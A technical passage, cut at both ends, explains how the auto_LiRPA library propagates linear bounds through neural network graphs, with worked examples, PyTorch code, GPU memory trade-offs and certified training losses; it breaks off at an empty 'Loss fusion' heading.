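Once the queue is empty, only input nodes have nonzero coefficients, so the output has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that the algorithm visits each operation exactly once, after all the operations that depend on it. It therefore adds each constant exactly once. Each visit replaces one term of the inequality with a bound on that term, so the final bound is sound if the individual rules are.

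The restriction in step 2 matters when the library bounds a hidden layer. A skip connection may also carry a value from an earlier layer to layers after the hidden one. If the count included those layers, it would never reach zero and the pass would stall.

### A skip connection worked by hand

The example network from the first section becomes a graph with a skip connection if its output also subtracts the first input:

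$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - x_1, \qquad x_1, x_2 \in [-1, 1].$$

Checking each combination of signs shows that $v$ is the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$, so its true range is $[0, 1]$.

Let $x$ be the input vector, $z = Wx$ the two sums, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, $s = h_1 + h_2$ and $p = x_1$, so that $v = s - p$. Two nodes use $x$, namely $z$ and $p$, so its count starts at 2. The count of every other node before the output starts at 1. For the upper bound, the pass goes as follows:

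| Node visited | Coefficients passed back | $d$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $v = s - p$ | 1 to $s$, −1 to $p$ | 0 |
| $s = h_1 + h_2$ | [1, 1] to $h$ | 0 |
| $p = x_1$ | [−1, 0] to $x$ | 0 |
| $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ | [½, ½] to $z$ | 2 |
| $z = Wx$ | [1, 0] to $x$ | 2 |

At $x$, the coefficients from the two branches add up to [0, 0], which leaves $v \le 2$.

IBP gives an upper bound of 5, because it adds 4 for the ReLU branch to 1 for $-x_1$. Running the backward pass on each branch separately and adding the results gives $3 + 1 = 4$. The 3 requires $x_1 = 1$ and the 1 requires $x_1 = -1$, which can't both be true. Adding the coefficients at the shared input first gives 2, because the $x_1$ terms cancel. The true maximum is 1, and the remaining gap comes from the linear upper bounds on the two ReLUs.

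The lower bound depends on the slopes. If the two lower lines have slopes $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, the result is

$$v \;\ge\; -\,|\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 - 1| - |\alpha_1 - \alpha_2|.$$

Setting both neurons' slopes to 0 gives a bound of −1, as does setting both to 1. Slopes of ½ give 0, which is exact. CROWN's usual rule allows only slopes of 0 or 1, but α-CROWN can find ½ by gradient steps. The library computes its bounds with PyTorch operations, so PyTorch can differentiate them with respect to the slopes. It can also differentiate them with respect to the network's weights, which certified training requires.

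### Why the program waits at shared nodes

In automatic differentiation, a program could follow each path through the graph separately and add the results at the end. This would take longer but give the same derivative, because derivative rules are linear in the incoming coefficient. Bounding rules for nonlinear operations aren't linear in that coefficient, because they use one bounding line when it is positive and the other when it is negative.

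Suppose a neuron $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, with $z$ in $[-2, 2]$, reaches the output along two paths with coefficients 1 and −1, so its total effect is zero. A program that waits for both paths adds the coefficients before relaxing $h$ and gets an upper bound of exactly 0. A program that processes each path as it arrives replaces $h$ with its upper line $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1$ on the first path and its lower line, say 0, on the second. The sum is $\tfrac{1}{2}z + 1$, which can be as large as 2, so this upper bound is valid but 2 too high.

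Waiting also saves time, because the counts allow auto_LiRPA to visit every operation once, however many paths run through it. Each residual block has two routes, so a chain of eight blocks has $2^8 = 256$ paths from input to output. A program that followed each path separately would repeat much of its work up to 256 times.

Intelligent Control Lab's *Propagation* describes a toolkit that also walks the graph breadth-first, with separate rules for each operation, and Luna implements a similar traversal in C++.

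### Forward, backward and hybrid modes

The library also has a forward mode, in which each node has a lower and an upper bound that are linear in the graph's inputs. Each operation computes its bounds from those of the nodes before it, so one pass bounds every neuron in the network. The amount of computation grows with the number of inputs that vary, because each bound has a coefficient for every one of them.

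The library can compute the intermediate bounds by one method and the final bounds by another, which gives several combinations:

| Name in the library | Intermediate bounds | Final bounds | Cost grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | IBP | IBP | network size only |
| CROWN-IBP | IBP | backward | number of outputs |
| Forward | forward | forward | number of varying inputs |
| Forward+Backward | forward | backward | number of varying inputs and outputs |
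| CROWN | backward | backward | number of hidden neurons and outputs |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so forward mode needs 3,072 coefficients per neuron for each bound. On the CIFAR-10 network from the first section, it therefore takes more computation than CROWN-IBP, which has ten rows, but less than full CROWN, which has 230,000. Forward mode is most useful for networks with few inputs and many outputs, such as image generators.

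Forward mode is usually looser than backward mode. Xu and colleagues show this on a small network without biases, which has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLU neurons each, and the weight matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ -3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inputs vary by up to 2 around $(0, 1)$, and every unstable neuron has a lower slope of 0. Checking each combination of signs gives the true range, which is about $[-33, 18.9]$.

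| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | −56 | 32 |
| Forward | −56 | 24.3 |
| Backward, with intermediate bounds from forward mode | −42 | 24.3 |
| True range | −33 | 18.9 |

The lower bounds differ because the first hidden neuron, $h_1$, affects the output through both neurons of the second hidden layer. Its coefficient is −3.5 through one and 2 through the other. The backward pass adds these to get −1.5, then replaces $h_1$ by a single line. Forward mode replaces $h_1$ before the two paths meet, using its upper line on one path and its lower line on the other. The same loss occurs when a backward pass handles shared nodes too early.

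### Other input regions

The graph algorithm ends with a linear function of the inputs. Only the last step, finding the smallest or largest value of that function, depends on the shape of the input region. For a region that contains every point within distance ε of $x_0$ in the $\ell_p$ norm, the lower bound is

$$a^\top x_0 + d - \varepsilon \|a\|_q, \qquad \tfrac{1}{p} + \tfrac{1}{q} = 1.$$

A box with equal sides is the case $p = \infty$ and $q = 1$. The library handles regions through separate classes, so users can add a new type of region without changing any bounding rule.

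Text needs a different kind of region. Xu and colleagues let up to δ words in a sentence change, each to a word from its own list of synonyms. A language model reads each word as a vector, and in the final linear bound each position contributes its own term. Let $c_i$ be the contribution of the original word at position $i$ and $m_i$ the smallest contribution of any of its synonyms. The lowest total for the first $i$ words with $j$ replacements is then

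$$g_{i,j} = \min\,(g_{i-1,j} + c_i,\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + m_i).$$

The program fills in this table word by word and takes the smallest total with at most δ replacements. For example, if replacing three words could lower the score by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, then allowing two replacements lowers the bound by 0.8. IBP could not use this limit on the models tested, so it had to assume that all words could change at once.

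### Perturbed weights

Weights are also input nodes of the graph, so the library can let them vary in the same way as the data. For example, a user can bound how far a network's output can move if its weights change slightly. When weights vary, the backward pass ends with one coefficient matrix for the data and one for each varying weight matrix.

In the first layer, the data are fixed and the weights vary, so their product is linear in the weights and needs no relaxation. At the point $x = (1, 0.5)$, the example network has $z_1 = 1.5$ and $z_2 = 0.5$. If each first-layer weight can change by up to 0.1, $z_1$ and $z_2$ can each change by up to $0.1 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Both stay positive, so the exact range of $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ is $[1.7, 2.3]$. From the second layer on, both the weights and the values they multiply vary, so the library has to use the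 planes for multiplication.

Xu's group used auto_LiRPA to train networks whose loss is guaranteed to stay low when the weights change slightly. Some researchers believe that such "flat" solutions work better on new data. The group trained small three-layer networks on 10% or 1% of the training images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. They then computed an upper bound on how much the loss could rise if each layer's weights moved by 1% of their overall size. With ordinary training, this bound was between 2.79 and 4.77 on MNIST and between 6.43 and 9.60 on FashionMNIST. Training on the bound reduced it to between 0.95 and 1.83 on MNIST and between 1.79 and 2.52 on FashionMNIST.

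These numbers overstate the difference in flatness to an unknown degree. The limit includes the looseness of the bounds, and training on a bound makes it tighter, so part of the drop may come from tighter bounds rather than a flatter loss. Test accuracy also tended to improve, especially with very large training batches, but Xu and colleagues say they cannot rule out that side effects of the new objective caused this.

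### What a user writes

The skip-connection example takes only a few lines of code:

```python
import torch
from auto_LiRPA import BoundedModule, BoundedTensor, PerturbationLpNorm

class Skip(torch.nn.Module):
    def __init__(self):
        super().__init__()
        self.hidden = torch.nn.Linear(2, 2, bias=False)
        self.total = torch.nn.Linear(2, 1, bias=False)
        self.skip = torch.nn.Linear(2, 1, bias=False)
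        self.hidden.weight.data = torch.tensor([[1., 1.], [1., -1.]])
        self.total.weight.data = torch.tensor([[1., 1.]])
        self.skip.weight.data = torch.tensor([[1., 0.]])

    def forward(self, x):
        return self.total(torch.relu(self.hidden(x))) - self.skip(x)

centre = torch.zeros(1, 2)
net = BoundedModule(Skip(), centre)
region = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=float("inf"), eps=1.0)
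box = BoundedTensor(centre, region)
lower, upper = net.compute_bounds(x=(box,), method="CROWN")
```

The class is ordinary PyTorch code and contains nothing about bounds. The last five lines follow the pattern in auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start*:

- `centre` holds one input with two coordinates, both zero.
- `BoundedModule` uses this input to build the graph and attaches a bounding rule to each operation. The input's values don't matter here, but its shape does.
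- `PerturbationLpNorm` describes the region, here every point whose coordinates differ from the centre by at most 1.
- `BoundedTensor` attaches the region to the centre. The model can still run on it normally and return an ordinary prediction.
- `compute_bounds` runs the algorithm. With slopes of 0 for the two tied neurons, the hand calculation above gives −1 and 2. Changing the method to `"IBP"` corresponds to −1 and 5.

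The method `"CROWN-Optimized"` turns on α-CROWN. auto_LiRPA's *Examples* compares bounding methods on a small, adversarially trained image classifier. IBP usually gives very loose bounds there, CROWN gives reasonably tight ones almost immediately, and α-CROWN gives the tightest within a few seconds.

Other options are mainly useful for building tools on the library. According to auto_LiRPA's *API Usage*, a user can supply the matrix that turns class scores into score differences. The bounding function can also return the coefficient matrices, bound any node inside the network, or accept intermediate bounds from an earlier call. Reusing intermediate bounds can save most of the computation when a program bounds many similar problems. CTRAIN, a library for certified training, uses auto_LiRPA's wrapped networks as its own models.

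### Adding an operation

If a network contains an operation that the library lacks, the user has to supply its bounding rules, following the procedure in auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*. The user first wraps the operation in a PyTorch function that has a name in ONNX, the standard network format, so that the library can recognise it in the graph. The user then writes a class containing the rules and passes the library a dictionary that links the name to the class.

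The class can contain up to four functions, one each for computing the operation's ordinary value, IBP interval, forward bounds and backward bounds. The backward function takes the coefficient matrices and the intervals of the operation's inputs, and returns new coefficients and constants. For an operation that adds a constant $c$ to every entry, the coefficients stay the same and each row's constant increases by $c$ times the sum of the coefficients in that row.

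Bounds for nonlinear operations are harder to derive. For $x^2$ on $[l, u]$, the chord $(l + u)x - lu$ is an upper bound, and the tangent at any point $m$, $2mx - m^2$, is a lower bound. The library's default IBP rule applies the function to both ends of the interval, but it is only for monotonic functions, which never switch between rising and falling. On $[-1, 2]$ it would give $[1, 4]$ for $x^2$, although $x^2$ can be 0. An IBP rule for squares must therefore check whether the interval contains 0.

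Mistakes of this kind are serious because Xu and colleagues' proof assumes the individual rules are correct. If one is wrong, the graph algorithm will still combine it with the correct ones and return bounds that look normal but may exclude outputs the network can produce.

### How the library has grown

The 2020 version already had more than 10,000 lines of code. Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA*, a copy of the project's front page, lists the main additions since then:

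| Date | Addition |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | DenseNet, ResNeXt and WideResNet image classifiers; several GPUs at once; loss fusion for cheaper training |
| October 2020 | compact GPU storage for convolutional layers |
| July 2021 | tuned slopes (α-CROWN) for ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max-pooling; fixed neuron signs for branch and bound (β-CROWN) |
| September 2022 | general cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation |
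| November 2022 | bounds on derivatives |
| September 2023 | tuned bounds for sine, cosine and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU; branch and bound for general nonlinear functions |
| March 2024 | bounds on the set of inputs that can lead to a given set of outputs |
| December 2025 | derivative bounds for networks with more nonlinear functions, including tanh and sigmoid |

auto_LiRPA now supports affine and convolutional layers, the common activation functions, max-pooling, multiplication and division, and the matrix products in Transformers. Several additions, such as tuned slopes and cutting planes, needed new mathematics because they change the relaxation itself. Their developers didn't have to rewrite them for every architecture because all architectures share the same graph algorithm.

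The library can also bound derivatives, because computing a derivative is a sequence of operations that it can treat as another graph. In the skip-connection example, the derivative of $v$ with respect to $x_1$ is $r_1 + r_2 - 1$, where $r_i$ is 1 if $z_i$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. Each $r_i$ lies in $[0, 1]$, so the derivative lies in $[-1, 1]$. Changing $x_1$ by 0.1 can therefore change $v$ by at most 0.1.

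Engineers use similar bounds to check controllers that contain neural networks. One way to prove that a controlled system settles is to find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls as the system moves. How fast it falls depends on its derivatives, so a proof over a whole region needs bounds on them, which the December 2025 additions provide.

The library has also become the core of α,β-CROWN, which won every VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2025. auto_LiRPA now requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later. Work on it continued into 2026, and the latest change listed in OpenTrain's *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* is dated 11 June.

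### Where it fails

A network that the library can process may still get bounds too loose to prove anything. Xu and colleagues tested two classifiers that judge whether a film review is positive, one a Transformer and the other an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Both had a single layer and ordinary training. The table gives the share of test sentences that each classifier labelled correctly and the share for which the library could prove that no allowed replacement changes a correct label:

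| Network | Correct without changes | Method | Verified, 1 word changed | Verified, up to 6 words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 82.0% | IBP | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer | 82.0% | Forward | 60.6% | 35.0% |
| Transformer | 82.0% | Forward+Backward | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| LSTM | 84.9% | IBP | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| LSTM | 84.9% | Forward | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | 84.9% | Forward+Backward | 0% | 0% |

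Linear bounds helped greatly on the Transformer but gave no benefit on the LSTM, probably because an LSTM multiplies nonlinear functions together at every word and feeds the result into the next step, so relaxation errors build up along the sentence. A change to the Transformer also contributed to its result. Xu's group removed the division by the standard deviation from its normalisation layers, which made the network easier to verify with little loss of accuracy.

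The bounds can also depend on how the user writes the model. Each rule bounds one operation in isolation, so two formulas for the same function may get different bounds. If $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, the planes for general products give $x \cdot x \ge -2x - 1$, which has a minimum of −3. The tangent rule for squares, taken at $m = 0$, gives the exact lower bound of 0. The general rule is looser because it treats the two factors as independent, and adding their coefficients afterwards can't correct this.

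If a network contains an operation without a rule, the library cannot compute any bounds until someone writes one. Later inputs must also have the same shape as the input used to build the graph, except for batch size. A recurrent network that reads one word at a time becomes a graph with a fixed number of steps, so a longer sentence needs a new graph.

Code that chooses between operations according to its input is more dangerous. Suppose a model applies one layer if the average pixel is bright and another if it is dark. A graph recorded from a bright sample image contains only the first layer. The library can then return bounds without an error, but they do not cover dark images, even if the input region contains some. Users can avoid this by computing both options and combining the results with operations the library supports, which keeps the whole calculation in the graph.

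## Bounding a large convolutional network on one GPU: memory, sparsity and batch size

Even when auto_LiRPA has a rule for every operation in a network, the calculation may not fit in the GPU's memory. The cause is usually the coefficient matrix, which tends to be far larger than the weights. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* gives the memory use of full CROWN as the largest product of two layers' neuron counts.

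### The memory for one layer

Take a convolutional layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 65,536 neurons, and suppose the layer before it has the same size. A dense coefficient matrix from one layer to the other has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns. With 4 bytes per number, it takes

$$65{,}536^2 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 17.2 \text{ GB}.$$

That covers only the lower bounds for one image. The upper bounds need a second matrix, which brings the total to 34.4 GB. While the GPU multiplies these matrices by a layer's weights, it has to hold both the old and the new versions, so the peak can approach 69 GB.

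*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) lists two GPUs available to entrants, a V100 with 16 GB and an A10G with 24 GB. α,β-CROWN ran on the A10G. One 17.2 GB matrix would not fit on the V100, and on the A10G it would leave no room for the second matrix.

The layer's weights take very little memory by comparison. A 3 × 3 convolution between two layers of 64 channels has 36,864 weights, or about 147 KB. Written out as an ordinary matrix, the same convolution would also take 17.2 GB, nearly all of it zeros. *Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) describes a program that writes convolutions out this way. This works for the 32 × 32 images in its tests, but for larger inputs the paper recommends PyTorch's convolution routines, which never build the weight matrix. These routines don't reduce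 the size of the coefficient matrix.

### Storing only each neuron's patch

Each neuron in a 3 × 3 convolution depends on a window of 3 × 3 positions in each of the 64 channels. Its row therefore has at most 576 nonzero coefficients out of 65,536. The "patches" representation stores only this window, which takes

$$65{,}536 \times 576 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 151 \text{ MB},$$

about 114 times less than the dense matrix. auto_LiRPA's compact storage for convolutions exploits this, as GPUPoly's small dense blocks do.

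Here too, the program works out where each window belongs instead of storing indices. The backward pass has the same two steps as before:

- At a ReLU, the program copies the slopes of the neurons inside each window and multiplies them by the window's coefficients, entry by entry. The sign of each coefficient still decides which line applies. The window stays the same size.
- At a convolution, each window grows as GPUPoly's blocks do. With a 3 × 3 filter and a step of 1, it becomes two positions wider.

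The bounds are the same as with the dense matrix because the coefficients outside the window are exactly zero. They stay zero at a ReLU and add nothing to the product at a convolution. The results can differ only in rounding, since the GPU may add the terms in a different order.

The saving shrinks as the pass moves back through more layers:

| 3 × 3 convolutions passed | Window | Memory per image, one side |
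|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 151 MB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 419 MB |
| 3 | 7 × 7 | 822 MB |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 2.0 GB |
| 10 | 21 × 21 | 7.4 GB |
| 15 | 31 × 31 | 16.1 GB |
| 16 | 33 × 33 | 18.3 GB |
| Dense matrix | whole layer | 17.2 GB |

As the windows grow, the patches eventually take more memory than the dense matrix, because windows near the edge extend beyond the image and the array also stores those positions. Convolutions with a stride of 2 make the windows grow faster. A program should therefore convert the patches to a dense matrix once the windows are nearly as large as the layer.

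Patches save no memory for fully connected layers, but these usually have fewer neurons. A dense matrix from 512 neurons back to the 65,536-neuron layer takes 134 MB, and one from ten outputs takes 2.6 MB. Most of the memory is used for hidden convolutional layers deep in the network, which have many rows and wide windows.

Patches also require every operation in the backward pass to preserve the regular grid of windows, which an operation that rearranges positions can break. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, which documents a MATLAB interface to α,β-CROWN, describes patches mode as efficient but unable to support all architectures. The alternative, matrix mode, is slower but supports more architectures. MathWorks gives no figures for the difference.

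*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* keeps the windows small in another way. Its Relaxed-CROWN goes back a fixed number of layers, then substitutes the linear bounds it has already computed for that layer in terms of the network's input. The result can be looser, because coefficients from paths that meet further back can no longer cancel before the program relaxes the neurons they share.

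### Bounding only the unstable neurons

A program can also reduce the number of rows by skipping stable neurons, as GPUPoly does. Luna, the C++ tool by LeCates and Wu, starts backward passes only from neurons that IBP leaves unstable, and the others keep their IBP intervals. If a tenth of the neurons in the example are unstable, the dense matrix shrinks from 17.2 GB to 1.7 GB and the 3 × 3 patches from 151 MB to 15 MB. The remaining patches no longer form a complete grid, so the program has to record which neuron each one belongs to.

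LeCates and Wu justify this by saying that the IBP intervals of stable neurons are as tight as CROWN's. The IBP intervals can be looser, but this doesn't matter as long as the sign of the neuron's input is certain. The argument doesn't apply to a sigmoid, because its bounding lines depend on the interval wherever it lies.

Luna skips the backward pass for a layer if the layer has no unstable neurons, if it is the first linear layer after the input, or if every earlier operation is one for which Luna treats IBP as exact, such as an affine layer. IBP is exact for the first layer if the input region is a box, but it is not always exact for two affine layers in a row, as in the example of the sum $z_1 + z_2$ in the first section. Reusing the IBP interval in such a case is sound but can loosen the final bound.

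### Working through the rows in chunks

The program can also process the rows in groups, as GPUPoly does. With 4,096 rows at a time, the dense matrix in the example takes 1.07 GB instead of 17.2 GB. The program repeats the pass 16 times and keeps only the final lower and upper limits from each group, which gives the same bounds. The running time need not rise much, because a product with 4,096 rows is still large enough to occupy a GPU. Very small groups would leave much of the GPU idle.

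α,β-CROWN has a setting for this, the CROWN batch size. Its default is 10^9 rows, far more than any layer in this section, so the user has to lower it before it has any effect.

Chunking saves less memory when the program will later differentiate the bounds, for example to tune slopes, because PyTorch keeps the arrays from every chunk until it has computed the gradients.

### Slopes

α-CROWN can need as much memory for its slopes as for its coefficients. The best slope for a neuron depends on which quantity the program is bounding, so each row can have slopes of its own. If all 65,536 neurons of one layer have separate slopes for the 65,536 neurons of the layer before, those slopes take another 17.2 GB.

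Storing fewer slopes saves memory. According to auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options*, the library by default tunes only the last layer's bounds and leaves the intermediate bounds fixed, so it needs slopes only for the rows of the final pass. If the user does tune the intermediate bounds, the program can store slopes for unstable neurons only. If a tenth of the neurons in both layers are unstable, this leaves a hundredth of the slopes, or 172 MB. α,β-CROWN stores only these slopes by default, and Luna creates its slopes during the first backward pass, after identifying the unstable neurons.

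The third option makes all neurons of a layer share one set of slopes for each earlier layer. The 17.2 GB then becomes 262 KB. The bounds stay sound, but they get looser when different rows need different slopes. This happens in the small network of the earlier sections. The sum $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)$ needs slopes of 0 to reach its exact lower bound of 0, while $v = y - x_1$ needs slopes of ½. If both use the same slope $a$ for the two neurons, the lower bounds are

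$$y \ge -2a, \qquad v \ge -|2a - 1|.$$

No value of $a$ makes both of them 0. auto_LiRPA's documentation describes the loss as slight and recommends the option for very large models.

### 32-bit or 64-bit numbers

Using 64-bit instead of 32-bit numbers doubles the size of every array, so the dense matrix in the example would take 34.4 GB. Computation is also slower, but 64-bit numbers carry about 16 significant decimal digits instead of 7, which matters when a proof depends on a bound only just above zero. The extra precision reduces rounding errors but does not make the verifier sound against them. Kaulen and colleagues list both formats for α,β-CROWN.

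### How the arrays grow with the batch

To bound several images or subproblems at once, the program adds a batch axis to most arrays. The table shows the sizes for 1,000 subproblems and nine score differences, at the layer with 65,536 neurons:

| Array | Axes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | no batch axis | unchanged |
| Lower and upper limits | 2 × batch × neurons | 0.52 GB |
| Coefficients, one side | rows × batch × neurons | 2.36 GB |
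| Constants, one side | rows × batch | 36 KB |
| Separate slopes, one side | rows × batch × neurons | 2.36 GB |

In a convolutional layer, the neuron axis splits into channel, height and width. At an affine layer, all subproblems use the same weights, so the program can treat the nine rows from each of the 1,000 subproblems as one 9,000-row matrix and multiply it by the weights once. At a ReLU, each subproblem has its own intervals and therefore its own slopes, which the program applies entry by entry.

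The final pass therefore uses little enough memory to run on many subproblems together, but computing the intermediate bounds takes too much. If the program bounds every neuron at the 7 × 7 stage, ten images need 8.2 GB for one side of the bounds.

Skipping stable neurons also becomes less effective in a batch, because the array must have the same number of rows for every image. The simplest solution is to keep each neuron that is unstable for at least one image. If every neuron had an independent 10% chance of being unstable, a batch of eight images would keep 57% of the rows. Subproblems of the same image share many more unstable neurons than unrelated images do, so batching them adds fewer rows.

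A larger batch raises throughput only while parts of the GPU are idle. Once the GPU is fully occupied, doubling the batch roughly doubles both the time and the memory, so throughput stays about the same. LeCates and Wu's timings show that the benefit of a GPU depends on the size of the job. They ran auto_LiRPA on one problem at a time, with a limit of 300 seconds. On networks for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, it finished 100 of 200 problems on 40 CPU cores and all 200 on an A100 GPU. On the tiny ACAS Xu networks, it took 13.1 seconds per problem with the GPU and 6.2 seconds without it. Much of that time was probably start-up, since even smaller networks took as long.

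### Measured memory

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured peak memory in auto_LiRPA and α,β-CROWN on GPUs with 48 GB. One test used a network with 4,096 input dimensions, a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and one output. Bounding a batch of 2,048 inputs with CROWN took 26.8 GB, although the weights took only about 4 GB. An array with one number per hidden neuron for each input in the batch takes 2.1 GB, so the remaining memory would hold about ten such arrays. Halving the batch should therefore save roughly 11 GB.

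They also tested fully connected networks whose hidden layers all have the same width. With four layers of 4,096 neurons, memory peaked at 3.8 GB. Their formula counts four weight matrices and a few coefficient matrices of 67 MB each, about 0.5 GB at most in total. They attribute the gap to memory use that the formula omits, such as data about the graph and fragmentation. Doubling the width raised the peak to 14.8 GB, close to the fourfold increase that the formula predicts. Counting matrices therefore predicts fairly well how memory grows, but a user still has to measure the actual peak on a small case.

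A third test ran ten rounds of branch and bound on an MNIST network with six layers of 256 neurons:

| Batch size | Subproblems processed | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 6,236 | 212 MB |
| 4,096 | 49,888 | 1,537 MB |

Each additional subproblem in the batch used about 0.37 MB of memory. If that rate held, a 24 GB GPU could process about 65,000 subproblems at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin do not give running times for the two batch sizes.

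They attribute almost all of the memory at the larger batch size to slopes and about 1.5 MB to the weights. One slope per neuron per subproblem would take only 25 MB, so their figure probably includes separate slopes for many bounded quantities, and perhaps the optimiser's copies. Slopes also took most of the memory on a large CIFAR-100 residual network, over 4 GB of a 4.6 GB peak.

Different batch sizes can distort such comparisons. α,β-CROWN can enlarge its batch automatically, but Vorobyov and Ilyushin's version for two GPUs had this turned off. In their early runs, the two programs were therefore doing different amounts of work, which gave the new version an apparent 27-fold advantage. They then fixed the batch size for both.

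### When memory runs out

PyTorch's "CUDA out of memory" error gives the size of the array it could not create, which often identifies the cause. The dense matrix in the example appears as a request for 16 GiB (17.2 GB). If the request shrinks in proportion to the batch size, the array has a batch axis. GPU monitoring tools can overstate memory use, because PyTorch keeps freed memory for reuse. In the test with 262,144 neurons, it had reserved 30.9 GB, while its arrays took at most 26.8 GB.

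At VNN-COMP, a crash scores zero, the same as a timeout, while a wrong answer loses 150 points. A verifier that runs out of memory therefore misses out on only the 10 points it might have earned on that problem.

If the GPU runs out of memory during branch and bound, or while bounding many images, the first thing to reduce is the batch size. A smaller batch leaves the bounds for each subproblem essentially unchanged, although the search may process fewer subproblems before the time limit. MathWorks gives α,β-CROWN's default batch size as 64, but the right value varies greatly with the network. The developers' settings for ACAS Xu, which MathWorks reproduces, use a batch of 1,000 together with shared slopes. For training a large CIFAR-10 network, auto_LiRPA's instructions also suggest a smaller batch for users with only one GPU.

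If the error occurs while the program bounds a single image, batch size is not the cause. The user can then check that the program uses patches, and lower the CROWN batch size so that it works in chunks. For a network with many classes, α,β-CROWN can also limit how many labels α-CROWN handles together. The default is 32, so the 99 score differences of a CIFAR-100 image take four groups. If the loss of precision is acceptable, the user can also halve the memory by switching from 64-bit to 32-bit numbers.

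Changes that loosen the bounds should come last: first sharing slopes, then taking all intermediate bounds from IBP, which saves the most memory.

Adding a second GPU has limited benefit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing the work. The first splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices, and it halved peak memory to 13.5 GB per GPU in the test with 262,144 neurons. To avoid constant communication between the GPUs, it uses IBP for some intermediate bounds. On a six-layer MNIST network, this moved the output bounds by up to 792, making them useless. The second splits only the weights and gave exactly the same bounds as one GPU. It cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks without a search, but saved nothing in the branch-and-bound test, where each GPU still needed 1,541 MB because the slopes were not split. Vorobyov and Ilyushin name splitting the slopes between GPUs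 as the next step.

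## Training networks through their bounds: loss fusion and what followed

Some networks have such loose bounds that a verifier can prove almost nothing about them. Certified training adjusts a network's weights until the bounds are tight enough for a proof. During training, the program has to compute bounds for every batch of images and keep the intermediate arrays until it has the gradients, so the memory limits described in the previous section are even stricter.

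### From a bound to a loss

Every step of bound propagation is an ordinary tensor operation, such as a matrix product, an absolute value, a choice between two numbers, or the division that gives the slope of a ReLU's upper bounding line. PyTorch can differentiate all of these, so it can compute how a small change in any weight affects the final bound.

In the small example network, the IBP upper bound on $y$ is the sum of the absolute values of the four first-layer weights, $1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4$. The derivative of this bound with respect to the weight from $x_1$ to $z_1$ is 1, so lowering that weight to 0.9 lowers the bound to 3.9.

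To train a classifier, the program needs a single number that summarises all the bounds for an image. Let $m_i$ be the correct class's score minus the score of class $i$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is

$$L = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i}\Big),$$

where $y$ is the correct class. This loss falls whenever one of the differences grows. Replacing each $m_i$ by its lower bound over the input region therefore gives an upper bound on the loss anywhere in the region. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, call this the verified loss.

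Suppose an image has score differences of 2 and 3, which give a loss of 0.17. If their lower bounds over the region are −1 and 0.5, the verified loss is 1.46. Gradient descent on the verified loss raises those lower bounds, and once both are positive, the network provably assigns the same label throughout the region.

Adversarial training attacks each image and trains on the worst input found, which gives a lower bound on the same worst-case loss. The resulting networks withstand attacks well, but the bounds computed for them are usually too loose to prove robustness.

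The function below computes the verified loss with IBP for a network with one hidden layer:

```python
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def verified_loss(W1, b1, W2, b2, x, y, eps):
    mu, rho = x @ W1.T + b1, eps * W1.abs().sum(dim=1)
    low, up = torch.relu(mu - rho), torch.relu(mu + rho)
    mu, rho = (up + low) / 2, (up - low) / 2
    D = W2[y].unsqueeze(1) - W2      # correct class minus each class
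    d = b2[y].unsqueeze(1) - b2
    centre = (D @ mu.unsqueeze(2)).squeeze(2) + d
    radius = (D.abs() @ rho.unsqueeze(2)).squeeze(2)
    return F.cross_entropy(-(centre - radius), y)
```

Calling `backward()` on the result gives the gradient for every weight, exactly as in ordinary training.

### One row for every class

IBP bounds can be very loose early in training, which makes training unstable. CROWN-IBP tightens them with a backward pass that starts from the differences between the true class's score and each other class's score. With $K$ classes, the pass carries $K - 1$ rows for each image, so it takes time proportional to $Kr$, where $r$ is the time for an ordinary pass.

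Nine rows per image are manageable on CIFAR-10, but Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, needs 199, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, needs 999. For a batch of 100 images at the 65,536-neuron layer of the previous section, the coefficients take 0.24 GB with ten classes, 5.2 GB with 200 and 26 GB with 1,000. Training needs such arrays for many layers at once.

### Loss fusion

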